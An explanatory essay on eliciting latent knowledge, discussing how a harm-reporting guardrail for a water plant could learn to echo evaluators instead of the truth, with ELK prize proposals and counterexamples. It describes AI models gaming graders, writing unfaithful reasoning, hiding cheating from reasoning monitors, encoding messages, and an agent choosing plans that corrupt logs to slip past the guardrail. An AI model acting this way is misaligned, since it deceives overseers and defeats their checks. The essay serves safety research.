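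The question of whether a distant future is good lies far outside this limit. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to reach such questions through a chain of trusted delegates. A person first uses narrow answers to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal. They choose the version they would most trust to make further decisions, or someone else if they prefer. That delegate chooses the next one in the same way, and this continues until a delegate understands enough to judge long-term consequences. All of this happens in the AI's predictions, and the AI takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

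Small errors could accumulate along the chain. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it whenever their choices shape who they will become. Manipulation is harder to deal with. Someone might watch a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, devote their life to making paperclips. Narrow questions wouldn't expose this, since nothing the person understands has gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many versions of the person who saw different adverts, and distrusting a conclusion that only one of them reaches.

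That remedy also has a counterexample. If people slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres, the sane version is the unusual one. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those that humans are adapted to, and they say the idea needs much more work. The chain is meant to define what a very capable AI should aim for, but the managers have to rule on a chemical this month, so they must decide for themselves which harms to ask about.

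### Matching the question to the predictor's concepts

Even if a question about kidney failure is well worded, the predictor might have no internal variable for kidney failure, or even for an individual resident. It could still forecast blood tests, hospital admissions and deaths. This difference between the predictor's concepts and the human concepts in the question is called *ontology mismatch*. Training would have to produce a way to compute the answer from the variables the predictor does have.

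The predictor's concepts might be finer than ours, like the points in space in the vault example, or broader, like social principles that predict what crowds do without referring to anyone's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that fit neither description. In 2021 they had no precise way to specify the correct translation, or to show that one always exists. They were unsure whether finding it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

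Sometimes the human concept is faulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses answering people who blame flu on bad air, or miasma. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say there was miasma, because the word refers to something real that makes people fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should say there was none, although the guests might see no difference. Christiano and colleagues consider this case too fuzzy to be a fair test of a reporter. The managers' word "contaminated" could be just as fuzzy if the new chemical harms people in a way that toxicology doesn't yet describe.

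A further objection comes from mathematical logic. A reporter is something like a dictionary that links each word in a question to some feature of the predictor, and training searches for a dictionary that makes the trainers' answers true. This is a weak requirement, because by Gödel's completeness theorem any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes all of them true, whatever the speakers meant. A reporter could therefore translate faithfully by its own dictionary and still give answers that don't match reality.

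Suppose the trainers label 200 past changes at other plants according to whether they caused kidney failure. They get 197 right, but answer "no" in three cases where doctors missed the disease. A dictionary that links "kidney failure" to actual kidney failure makes 197 of the answers true. One that links it to *diagnosed* kidney failure makes all 200 true, so training favours it. Without the three mistakes, the two dictionaries would fit the answers equally well.

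The theorem allows an interpretation built from any objects, so it doesn't prove that every predictor contains the material for a convenient dictionary. Asking more questions also rules out many bad dictionaries. One that links "kidney" to eggs through some coincidence will probably fail when the trainers ask about dialysis. Bengio and colleagues expect this sort of cross-checking to fix the meaning of the Scientist AI's statements, though they treat that as an assumption to test. Cross-checking is weakest against a meaning like "diagnosed kidney failure", which differs from the intended one only when the diagnosis is wrong. In those cases, the trainers are least likely to know the correct answer.

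## Why correct harm labels do not settle which report is learned

Suppose the managers try to produce the right reporter by using good labels. They gather 1,000 past changes at other plants, which local review teams judged harmful or safe, and train a reporter to give the same verdicts. In 20 cases the change poisoned people and the local team missed it, so the label is "safe". Suppose also that the predictor can identify what happened in every case, and that reporters answer only yes or no. The managers then hire an investigator, who tests the tap water, reads the medical records and corrects all 20 labels.

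| Reporter | Original labels matched | Corrected labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 980 | 1,000 |
| Simulator of the review teams | 1,000 | 980 |
| Simulator of the investigator | 980 | 1,000 |

As in the undiagnosed kidney cases, a simulator of the people who made the mistaken labels matches those labels better than the direct translator does. After the labels are corrected, that simulator does worse than the translator, but a simulator of the investigator does exactly as well as the translator. More cases would not break this tie in the translator's favour, because both reporters match the label when the investigator is right, and only the simulator matches it when the investigator is wrong.

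The correction is still worthwhile. If the investigator catches nine in ten harms and raises no false alarms, a guardrail that relies on the simulated investigator and has a threshold of 0.05 passes only actions with a true risk below about 5.6 percent. That is far stricter than a guardrail that relies on the simulated review team.

Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that no simulator could match. They imagine a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator supplies the correct label, so a simulator of the observer gets this case wrong. But a reporter could match the operator's labels by checking for all hundred flaws. It would still reason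 as a person does, only more thoroughly, and would miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

They then suppose that people could use machine learning to find and adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people using it could label the footage but not the diamond's location.

### The training problem as a diagram

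Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem for labels with mistakes and another for correct labels. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which an arrow means that one variable depends on another. Some variables are facts about the world, one is the agent's decision and one is its reward. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent sees that variable before it decides.

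In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code, and an agent learns to predict whether each piece is correct. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer, D, matches the engineer's verdict, E, and 0 otherwise. The truth about the code, Y, can therefore affect the reward only through the engineer. When the code is easy, the engineer can see whether it is correct, so the causal diagram has an arrow from Y to E. When the faults are subtle, the engineer has to guess.

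An answer is truthful if D equals Y. It is honest if D is the most probable value of Y under the agent's own model of the world, which the formula marks with an A:

$$D = \arg\max_{y} P_A(Y = y \mid \text{what the agent observes})$$

In Friedl and colleagues' example, a football referee is honest but not truthful when repeating a linesman's rare mistake, or when overruling a correct call because of a false belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

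If an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its best guess is always right, and honest answers are the same as truthful ones. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty too, provided the trainers could always recognise a true answer. The evaluation simulator instead gives its best guess about the verdict:

$$D = \arg\max_{y} P_A(E = y \mid \text{what the agent observes})$$

The theorems concern *robustly capable* agents, which earn the highest possible reward under every set of conditions considered.

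### Labels with mistakes

Every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training (Theorem 5.1). A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

Suppose the engineer always approves date calculations that fail only in leap years. An agent that has learned about both the fault and the engineer's habit earns 1 for answering "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". A robustly capable agent gives the answer with the higher reward, so it answers "correct" even though its own model implies that the code is wrong. Random slips needn't have this effect. If the engineer presses the wrong button 5 percent of the time, the true answer still earns the reward in 95 percent of cases.

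AI evaluators can also make systematic mistakes. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation. The checker missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation, and 51 percent when it also received the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why. If a checker like this supplied the labels, its errors would depend partly on text the agent writes, and the agent might learn to predict those errors.

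Friedl and colleagues deal with single answers. A harm-probability report is a number, and there the pull towards the evaluator is wider than the theorem implies. A common training method gives a reported probability q a score of log q if the label is "harmful" and log(1 − q) if it is "safe". When the review team supplies the labels, the average score is

$$P(J)\log q + (1 - P(J))\log(1 - q)$$

The reporter's average score is highest when q equals P(J). For the new chemical, P(H) was 0.30 and P(J) was 0.022. Both are below one half, so the best single guess for each is "no harm", and there is no learnable mistake in the theorem's sense. The reporter still scores better on average by reporting 0.022 than by reporting 0.30.

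Random labeling errors also add to the false-alarm rate. If the team enters the wrong label 5 percent of the time, a reporter that learns this error rate gives even a nearly harmless change a harm probability of about 5 percent, which reaches the threshold.

### Labels without mistakes

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

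In the proof, an agent might acquire either the goal of giving true answers or the goal of matching the engineer's verdict. If the engineer judges every training example correctly, the same answers achieve both goals and earn the full reward. The two agents' answers differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest agent that spots such a fault answers "incorrect", while the simulator matches the engineer's verdict and answers "correct". The training examples included no such code, so the rewards did not favor either agent.

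Learning to report judged harm instead of actual harm is a special case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays capable under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues first prove a general version. Whenever two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between them may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

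The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens. It also depends heavily on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. So a method might produce direct translators every time and still fall under the theorem if the developers had no grounds to expect this.

Developers can avoid the theorem's conclusion if they know of a bias in training that favours honest agents, or if they train on the agent's internal states as well as its answers. Researchers have proposed penalties and other training changes to do this. Bengio and colleagues try to create such a bias by how they write the Scientist AI's training data.

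A mild preference for honest agents does not avoid the result of Theorem 5.1, because the simulator earns more reward than the honest agent in that setting. But real networks are rarely robustly capable. A network that learns the managers' 1,000 labels imperfectly might miss the pattern in the 20 wrong ones and stay closer to the truth.

Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward. This assumption is reasonable when the managers train on past changes. It fails if they keep training the guardrail on the results of its own decisions, because a refusal stops the change, so nobody finds out what the change would have done.

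Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Without that assumption, they point out, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that isn't in the agent's model. The managers are therefore probably in a worse position than the theorems imply, because if the variables differ, a reporter could go wrong even if it had no tendency to imitate the evaluator.

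### Which reporter is easier to learn

If both reporters fit the correct labels, which one is learned may depend on which is simpler. Christiano and colleagues first give a reason to hope that the direct translator is simpler. A human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, with all their concepts and the relations between them, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept inside the predictor. If the managers ask only about kidney failure, the translator needs very few of these rules, but the simulator still needs much of the human model.

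However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the people it simulates, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room. The translator's rule is fairly short if the predictor represents solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields. If the predictor's concepts differ enough from ours, the simulator becomes simpler than the translator. They admit that this example isn't realistic, but existing networks look complex enough inside that translation could already be complicated.

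If the predictor has learned from human writing, this may further increase the chance that training produces a human simulator. To forecast what people write, the predictor needs some model of how they judge evidence. A simulator can reuse that model instead of learning one from scratch, which removes much of its disadvantage.

Favoring faster reporters gives the translator a better chance. To answer a question, the simulator has to work out what a person would infer from all the evidence, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues find this more hopeful than the argument from simplicity, but it works only if the training cases require difficult inferences. If a person could work out every case easily, simulating that person takes little computation. Cases that are too hard for either reporter, such as one that depends on the contents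 of an encrypted message, don't separate the two.

Wrong labels can outweigh an advantage in simplicity. Take a learner that halves a reporter's starting weight for each extra bit of description, like the prior in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal. Suppose the direct translator gives each of the 20 missed poisonings a 90 percent probability of harm. It then gives each wrong label a probability of only 10 percent, while the simulator of the review teams gives it nearly 100 percent. Over the 20 labels, the translator loses by a factor of

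$$10^{20} \approx 2^{66}$$

The translator is therefore learned only if its description is more than 66 bits shorter than the simulator's. That is roughly the information in eight characters of text, so a clearly simpler translator could still be learned despite the mistakes. But with a million labels and the same error rate, its description would have to be about 66,000 bits shorter, even though neither reporter's description had changed. Once the investigator corrects the labels, the penalty disappears, and the choice between the translator and a simulator of the investigator depends only on which has the shorter description.

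### Evidence on how models generalise

Christiano and colleagues thought that training on easy cases could plausibly produce a reporter that is truthful on hard ones. The predictor already represents what is happening, so translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. But they didn't want to rely on this. Later experiments have tested how far the effects of narrow training generalize, though not on concealed harm.

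Training on narrow examples sometimes changes a model's behavior far beyond them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from 2025 in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model also began to suggest that bored users try expired medicines, and its ideas for making money all involved theft and violence. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and the model also expressed 19th-century views about women. If a few narrow examples can bring out a broad tendency that a model already has, correct answers about visible harm might bring out a broad tendency to answer truthfully.

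In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten reports, Richard Qi and colleagues found a much narrower effect. To see how flawed grading affects behaviour, they trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the tasks with the worst grading they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt saying it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

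A reporter with a similar split might satisfy the grader on questions that resemble its training questions and answer honestly elsewhere. That would be a serious problem for a guardrail because its queries would closely resemble the training questions. But Qi and colleagues deliberately chose flawed tasks, so their experiment is closer to Theorem 5.1 than to Theorem 5.2, and correct grading might have had a different effect.

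Models also give incomplete accounts of their own reasoning. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications.

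Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The low percentages may therefore exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning was. The false justifications are stronger evidence against a natural tendency towards truth, because the models wrote reasons that had not produced their answers. But the experiments concern what models write about themselves, and a model could describe itself inaccurately while reporting accurately on water pipes.

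Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most of the safety-relevant properties of their Gemini model seem to come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, and from supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to matter less. A model may therefore lean strongly towards one reporter before anyone trains it on harm labels.

Developers would need to know which report training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If the method can measure honesty about facts the trainers cannot see, developers could use an estimate instead of assuming that training favours neither report. They would still need a way to recognise this honesty, which is hard for the same reason that concealed harm is hard to label.

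Current models differ widely in how often they satisfy a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Differences this large suggest that developers' choices strongly influence this behaviour. But the benchmark counts only the cheating its scoring detects, so a low rate doesn't establish that a model would report a harm its graders could not see.

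### Training pressure on written reasoning

A small Google training run is a related case. The training signal acted on a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The fall in those terms is a poor guide to how much open cheating remained. The passage of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that Cheng quotes also reports that signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If the number of cheats rose in the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned cheats would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

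Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read a model's reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that strategies like this seem to have put too little pressure on the reasoning to meaningfully harm it, although indirect pressure may be making monitoring harder.

When training rewards or penalizes a model for what it writes, the model can cheat less or write less about cheating. Similarly, a reporter trained on the review team's labels can get a perfect score by reporting only the harm that the team would notice. In both cases, the score depends on the evidence an evaluator sees, so it can improve without bringing the result closer to what the developers want.

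The run's figures measure whether the model mentioned its own cheating, not whether it reported a hidden fact about the outside world, such as harm. The run shows how feedback on visible signs can go wrong, but it provides no direct evidence about which reporter training on correct harm labels would produce.

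## Training methods proposed to favour the direct translator

If correct labels can't determine which report a model learns, the managers need another change to training that makes the direct translator score better than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues examined several such changes in 2021, and ARC then held a contest for more. Under their strict standard, a method fails as soon as someone can describe a possible predictor and a possible observer for which a bad reporter does at least as well in training as the direct translator. Such a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work on a real network.

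Probabilities are awkward to grade. If the water stayed clean, a harm report of 90 percent was probably poor, but nobody can say it was definitely wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest getting round this by drawing many samples from the predictor. The reporter can then answer yes or no about each predicted future, and the guardrail uses the share of yes answers:

$$P(H \mid a) \approx \frac{\text{futures in which the reporter answers "harm"}}{\text{futures drawn}}$$

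If 300 of 1,000 futures drawn for the new chemical contain a poisoning, the direct translator's report is 0.30.

### Better observers

The managers could start by improving the labels. The investigator they hired already tests tap water, and they could give the investigator more time and AI assistants. A simulator of the unaided investigator would then get some labels wrong that the direct translator gets right. Some researchers hope to train such AI assistants safely through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, or by splitting tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check.

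Even if the assistants work perfectly, training can produce a simulator of the investigator and the assistants together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in *ELK prize results* that this is what it really means by a human simulator, which models the limit people would reach if they used each AI to help train a better one. ARC concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might even answer every question correctly, but it knows of no argument that establishes either.

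A more ambitious proposal, *imitative generalisation*, has people adopt whichever model of the world machine learning finds to forecast best. That model may have no variable for metal in tap water, as with the diamond in the vault. Christiano and colleagues reply that people could study the model directly. They compare this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our universe. Finding the tables and people in it might take only a few years, even if discovering its rules unaided would have taken tens of thousands. However, they couldn't specify how people would recognise the right match between parts of the model and familiar things, and a search guided by people's labels might find the human simulator again.

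Some contest entrants wanted to train the reporter in simulated worlds, where the software records what happened. Software simulating a plant, for example, could correctly label every concealed poisoning. ARC objects that sufficiently realistic simulations are too hard to build, and that a reporter might translate faithfully in the simulation but not in the real world. Developers could have an AI learn the simulation from data, but would then have to elicit that AI's latent knowledge.

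The Alignment Research Center warned in its contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that better data alone probably can't solve ELK. A method probably has to score the model's internal structure as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues later proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent.

### Penalties on the reporter

A penalty changes what training minimises:

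$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost of wrong answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If two reporters answer every training question correctly, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

Penalties on complexity and computation time can both favour the simulator, because the translator's work can grow with the predictor while the simulator's stays the same. Christiano and colleagues made this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, but people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and recognise objects by how they move and flicker. The direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its description grows in proportion to the object's size. The simulator only has to describe how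 the object behaves, and that description grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator can be both simpler and faster. The same could happen at the plant if the predictor tracks individual metal ions and the managers ask about "contaminated water".

A more promising penalty depends on how far the reporter has to follow the predictor's calculation. Suppose the predictor works out a month at the plant one day at a time. The direct translator can answer "harm" once the calculation reaches the day that metal gets to the taps. The human simulator needs the complete sensor logs, which the predictor finishes last. Penalising the reporter for each day of calculation it follows should therefore favour the direct translator.

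Christiano and colleagues answer with a counterexample in which a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. A similar counterexample applies to the plant. Suppose training uses 1,000 predicted futures of 30 days each. In 100 of them the change poisons people, on day 10 on average, and the review team would notice. The other 900 are harmless, but in 50 of those a data link fails on day 1 and the logging software repeats the last normal readings for the rest of the month. Training adds a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and 0.0005 for each day of calculation.

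A third possible reporter takes a shortcut. Like the translator, it answers "harm" when it finds a poisoning. But it answers "no harm" as soon as it finds either that nobody will be poisoned or that the review team will see nothing wrong. When the data link fails, it stops on day 1 and skips the remaining 29 days.

| Reporter | Wrong answers | Days calculated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 30,000 | 15.0 |
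| Direct translator | 0 | 28,000 | 14.0 |
| Shortcut reporter | 0 | 26,550 | 13.3 |

The penalty rules out the plain human simulator, but training now favours the shortcut. Looking for early signs of what the team will see also takes some computation, which the table doesn't include. With a very large predictor, this computation would be small compared with the days saved.

Now an AI agent proposes to update the logging software on day 1 so that it repeats old readings, and to add the new chemical on day 3. In 30 percent of the predicted futures, metal reaches the taps on day 10. The direct translator reports 0.30 and the guardrail blocks the plan. The shortcut reporter stops on day 1 in every future and reports 0, so the plan goes ahead. If the plan corrupted the logs on day 12 instead, the shortcut reporter would find the poisoning first and also report 0.30. An agent that searches for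 plans that pass would therefore tend to find ones that corrupt the logs before the harm occurs.

The managers could add a training case in which the logs froze but the investigator found a poisoning. The shortcut reporter gets this case wrong, which raises its penalty to about 14.3, so training favours the translator. But another shortcut could report "safe" as soon as it can predict that the investigator will find nothing, perhaps because a crew flushes the taps before each test. If the investigator then misses a poisoning, the label will be "safe" and training will reward the new shortcut.

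A better reply is that the shortcut reporter still has to check the other 950 futures for real poisonings, so it contains something like a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues hoped that imitative generalisation could learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate pieces, so that people could discard the shortcuts. This would need penalties strong enough to force most bad reporters into that form, which they thought plausible but less than 50 percent likely.

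Contest entrants proposed related penalties based on how many of the predictor's internal values a reporter reads. ARC found that these fail in almost the same way, because a reporter can sometimes work out what people will believe from fewer values than it needs to work out what is true. Requiring the reporter to read a small, fixed set of values avoids this, but the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place.

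Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters for increasingly strong predictors, and penalising only the difference between each reporter and the next. The first predictor might be so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. At each later step, a small update to the translator should be easier to learn than a switch to simulation. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope.

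The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second, different way of forecasting. The plant's predictor might first rely on statistics from past changes and later learn pipe chemistry too. The reporter would then need a new translator for the chemistry, and adding a human simulator might be easier. It could end up translating the statistics faithfully but answering as a person would about everything the predictor infers from chemistry, including the metal.

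### Consistency checks

A direct translator's answers all come from one model of the world, so they should be consistent. If the trainers ask about corrosion, metal and illness across many plans, they might detect a human simulator because its answers form patterns that make no sense.

Christiano and colleagues describe one such pattern for the vault. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. People estimate a 1 percent chance that the vault succeeds and a 1 percent chance that it tampers with the camera. Some plans repeatedly access one place in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera, so it gives these plans a 49 percent chance of tampering. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time.

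In about half of cases, the human simulator has to choose between two explanations that people find equally likely, tampering and a safe diamond. It therefore reports each in about 25 percent of all cases, but almost never both together. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 percent, and its two reports are independent. The trainers could penalise the simulator for the unexplained correlation between its two reports.

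Another method penalises answers that change sharply after a small change inside the predictor, which would favour the direct translator. If the plant's cloudiness sensor reacts only when the metal exceeds 1 milligram per litre, the human simulator's answer jumps from "harm" to "no harm" as the predicted level falls from 1.01 to 0.99, although the danger has hardly changed. But ARC points out that a small change inside the predictor may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a faithful translator should then change its answer abruptly.

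Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor and would produce nonsense if attached to another, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the sensor logs in the same way. A bad reporter can escape the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and answering nonsensically when attached to any other. Memorising a predictor is easy if its description is short, and even a large system can have a short description, as in the Game of Life, where three rules can govern an enormous number of cells.

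All of these checks have a more general weakness. A reporter can compute which answers would look consistent to the people checking and give those. This need not take more computation than answering truthfully, even though the reporter has to represent where people's expectations are wrong. It could learn this from a model only twice the size of the people's own, while the real predictor might be a trillion times larger.

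Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator outputs that corroding pipes lead to metal in the water because the predictor contains that relationship, while a human simulator outputs the same thing because it has searched for a story that people would accept. If training could distinguish these reasons, it could reward the first, but they had no precise definition of a reason.

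### Rewards for answers that vary with the predictor's state

Suppose two predicted futures have identical logs, but only one has metal in the water. The predictor's internal state differs between them, and so does the direct translator's answer, but the human simulator gives the same answer for both. Several contest entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's state.

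ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary starting number for generating random choices. In the new-chemical example, 300 of the 1,000 futures contain a poisoning, but someone reading the logs might put the risk at 2 percent. The reporter could answer "harm" whenever the last digits of an irrelevant variable, such as the predicted air temperature, fall in a range that covers 2 percent of futures, or about 20 of them. It would then report a probability of 0.02, and its answers would depend on the predictor's state but not on the metal. A stronger reward for variation could increase the number of "harm" answers, but it would do the same for a harmless chemical.

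A more careful version rewards answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal values or to forecast what happens next. True statements about the pipes should help with this, unlike random answers. ARC awarded more prizes for this idea than for any other.

The reporter could still pass information to the second AI in code, for instance through its choice of words. Trainers can make a code harder to use by stripping out wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. But people are unsure of the answers to many questions, and the reporter could choose those answers to carry a message. ARC gives the example of events on the dark side of the moon, which hardly affect anything else the trainers ask about. The trainers could drop irrelevant questions like that, but the managers care most about whether someone tampered with the sensors, and that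 answer could also be part of the code and may be one of those the reporter is freest to choose.

### Keeping models of people out of the reporter

A human simulator has to model human reasoning, so training might detect and penalise that model. In a "mind-blindness" proposal, one network learns to predict what people believe about the plant. A second network, the detector, learns to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from the reporter's. Training then rewards the reporter for answering correctly while making the detector fail. A direct translator should do well because it doesn't need to predict what the review team would think.

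ARC answers that a reporter can contain a human simulator in scrambled form. Cryptographers think it plausible that a program can be scrambled so well that other people can run it but can't learn how it works. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the proposals ARC received. If the simulator is much simpler than the translator, it may still be simpler after scrambling. ARC gave proposals of this kind honourable mentions.

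Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter blocked from using the predictor's own model of people could build a separate model of human reasoning, which might still be simpler than translation. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is only one example of a reporter that reasons for itself instead of reading the predictor. At the plant, such a reporter might never model the review team. It could instead learn its own rule that normal readings mean safe water, and still miss the metal.

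Other designs include a human imitator on purpose. Partway through a forecast, the predictor translates its state into the beliefs of a frozen model of a person. That model reasons further, and the predictor translates the result back into its own terms and finishes the forecast. For example, if the predictor has inferred that the pipes are corroding and passes this on, the imitator can help predict what happens next, whereas passing on only what the team would believe wastes the imitator's reasoning and makes the forecast worse. Training for good forecasts should therefore encourage faithful translation.

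But a predictor might get more help from the imitator by giving it a false description of the world. In ARC's example, the predictor needs the result of a calculation, so it describes a world in which a computer in the corner is running that calculation and everything depends on the output. The imitator then does the calculation, working from a description that has almost nothing to do with the real plant. The predictor could also describe the readings of many imaginary sensors. This description would be accurate and useful in ordinary cases, but would leave out any harm that those sensors also miss.

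### The outcome of the prize

The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. The rules had offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising new idea. Prizes went to proposals that survived every counterexample ARC had already listed, so that the judges needed a further assumption to break them. Winning a prize did not mean that a proposal solved ELK.

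The judges found several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to them, but at a high level most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered. The proposals converged more than the judges had expected.

Before the contest, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. The failures show that the obvious fixes aren't guaranteed to work, and help identify when they might. Many of the counterexamples apply only if the translator is far more complex or slower than a simulator, which may not be true of a real predictor of water plants.

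For developers who have to act now, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will probably fail by imitating people, so an alarming answer that people would not have given deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it. Some contest entrants suggested keeping the reporters that agree with the rest instead. ARC notes that this helps only if training has already produced some direct translators. If simulators are easier to learn, most of the reporters may be simulators that agree with each other.

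### Describing the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris et al., 2026) extends the idea of better observers. Developers label each training example with a description of the evaluator who gave the feedback, then deploy the model with a description of a stricter evaluator than any in the training data. At the plant, some records might carry the label "review team with one month of logs" and others "investigator with tap-water samples". Developers would then ask the deployed guardrail for the verdict of an evaluator who misses nothing.

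In one of two experiments, Harris and colleagues tested this on agreement with users. They gave a small language model a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Wrongly agreeing with the user earned a reward of s, between 0.5 and 1.5, while correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1. A label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, from 33 percent for s = 0.5 to 100 percent for s = 1.5. After training, they gave the model the label 0 percent.

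Models trained without labels wrongly agreed with the user in 47.9 percent of cases on average. With labels the rate fell to 21.6 percent, and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 percent. Random labels made no real difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. But of nine runs that differed only in their random seed, six learned to follow the label and three didn't improve.

The rewards explain part of the effect. Without a label, wrongly agreeing earned 1 on average, the same as correctly disagreeing, so checking the sum did not increase the model's average reward. With a label below 67 percent, disagreeing earned more. About half of the labelled examples therefore already rewarded the truth, and the model could identify them from the label. Setting the label to 0 percent extended a pattern the model could learn from its training.

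The other experiment was a harder test in this respect, because all of its training data were slanted. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each article with its viewpoint. They then asked the model to act as an unbiased evaluator, a role that had never appeared in training. It scored 64.8 percent for even-handedness, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0 percent before any slanted training, so the labels recovered a little less than half of the even-handedness lost through training on the slanted articles. The grader was an AI from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction.

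Neither task contained a concealed fact. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, and a reader can judge an article's slant by reading it. The experiments show that a description can steer a model away from an evaluator's known faults, but not that it would make the model report something the evaluator could not have seen.

Asking for an ideal evaluator's judgement may still produce a simulation of a person. The guardrail could learn to predict what a person fitting a given description would conclude, and then apply this to an unusually careful person. ARC had already raised this problem about contest entries that proposed training on a series of increasingly good overseers. A model trained on the first N overseers may learn to imitate a later one, M, instead of reporting the truth. If M's verdict is easier to compute than a direct translation, nothing in training favours the translation, and M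 may still miss the metal.

Numbering the overseers helps because the model then has to reproduce each one's particular mistakes. But it may do this by learning how the labels were produced, and it is unclear how an "overseer 1,000" who never supplied a label would fit that pattern. The model might treat the number as a typo.

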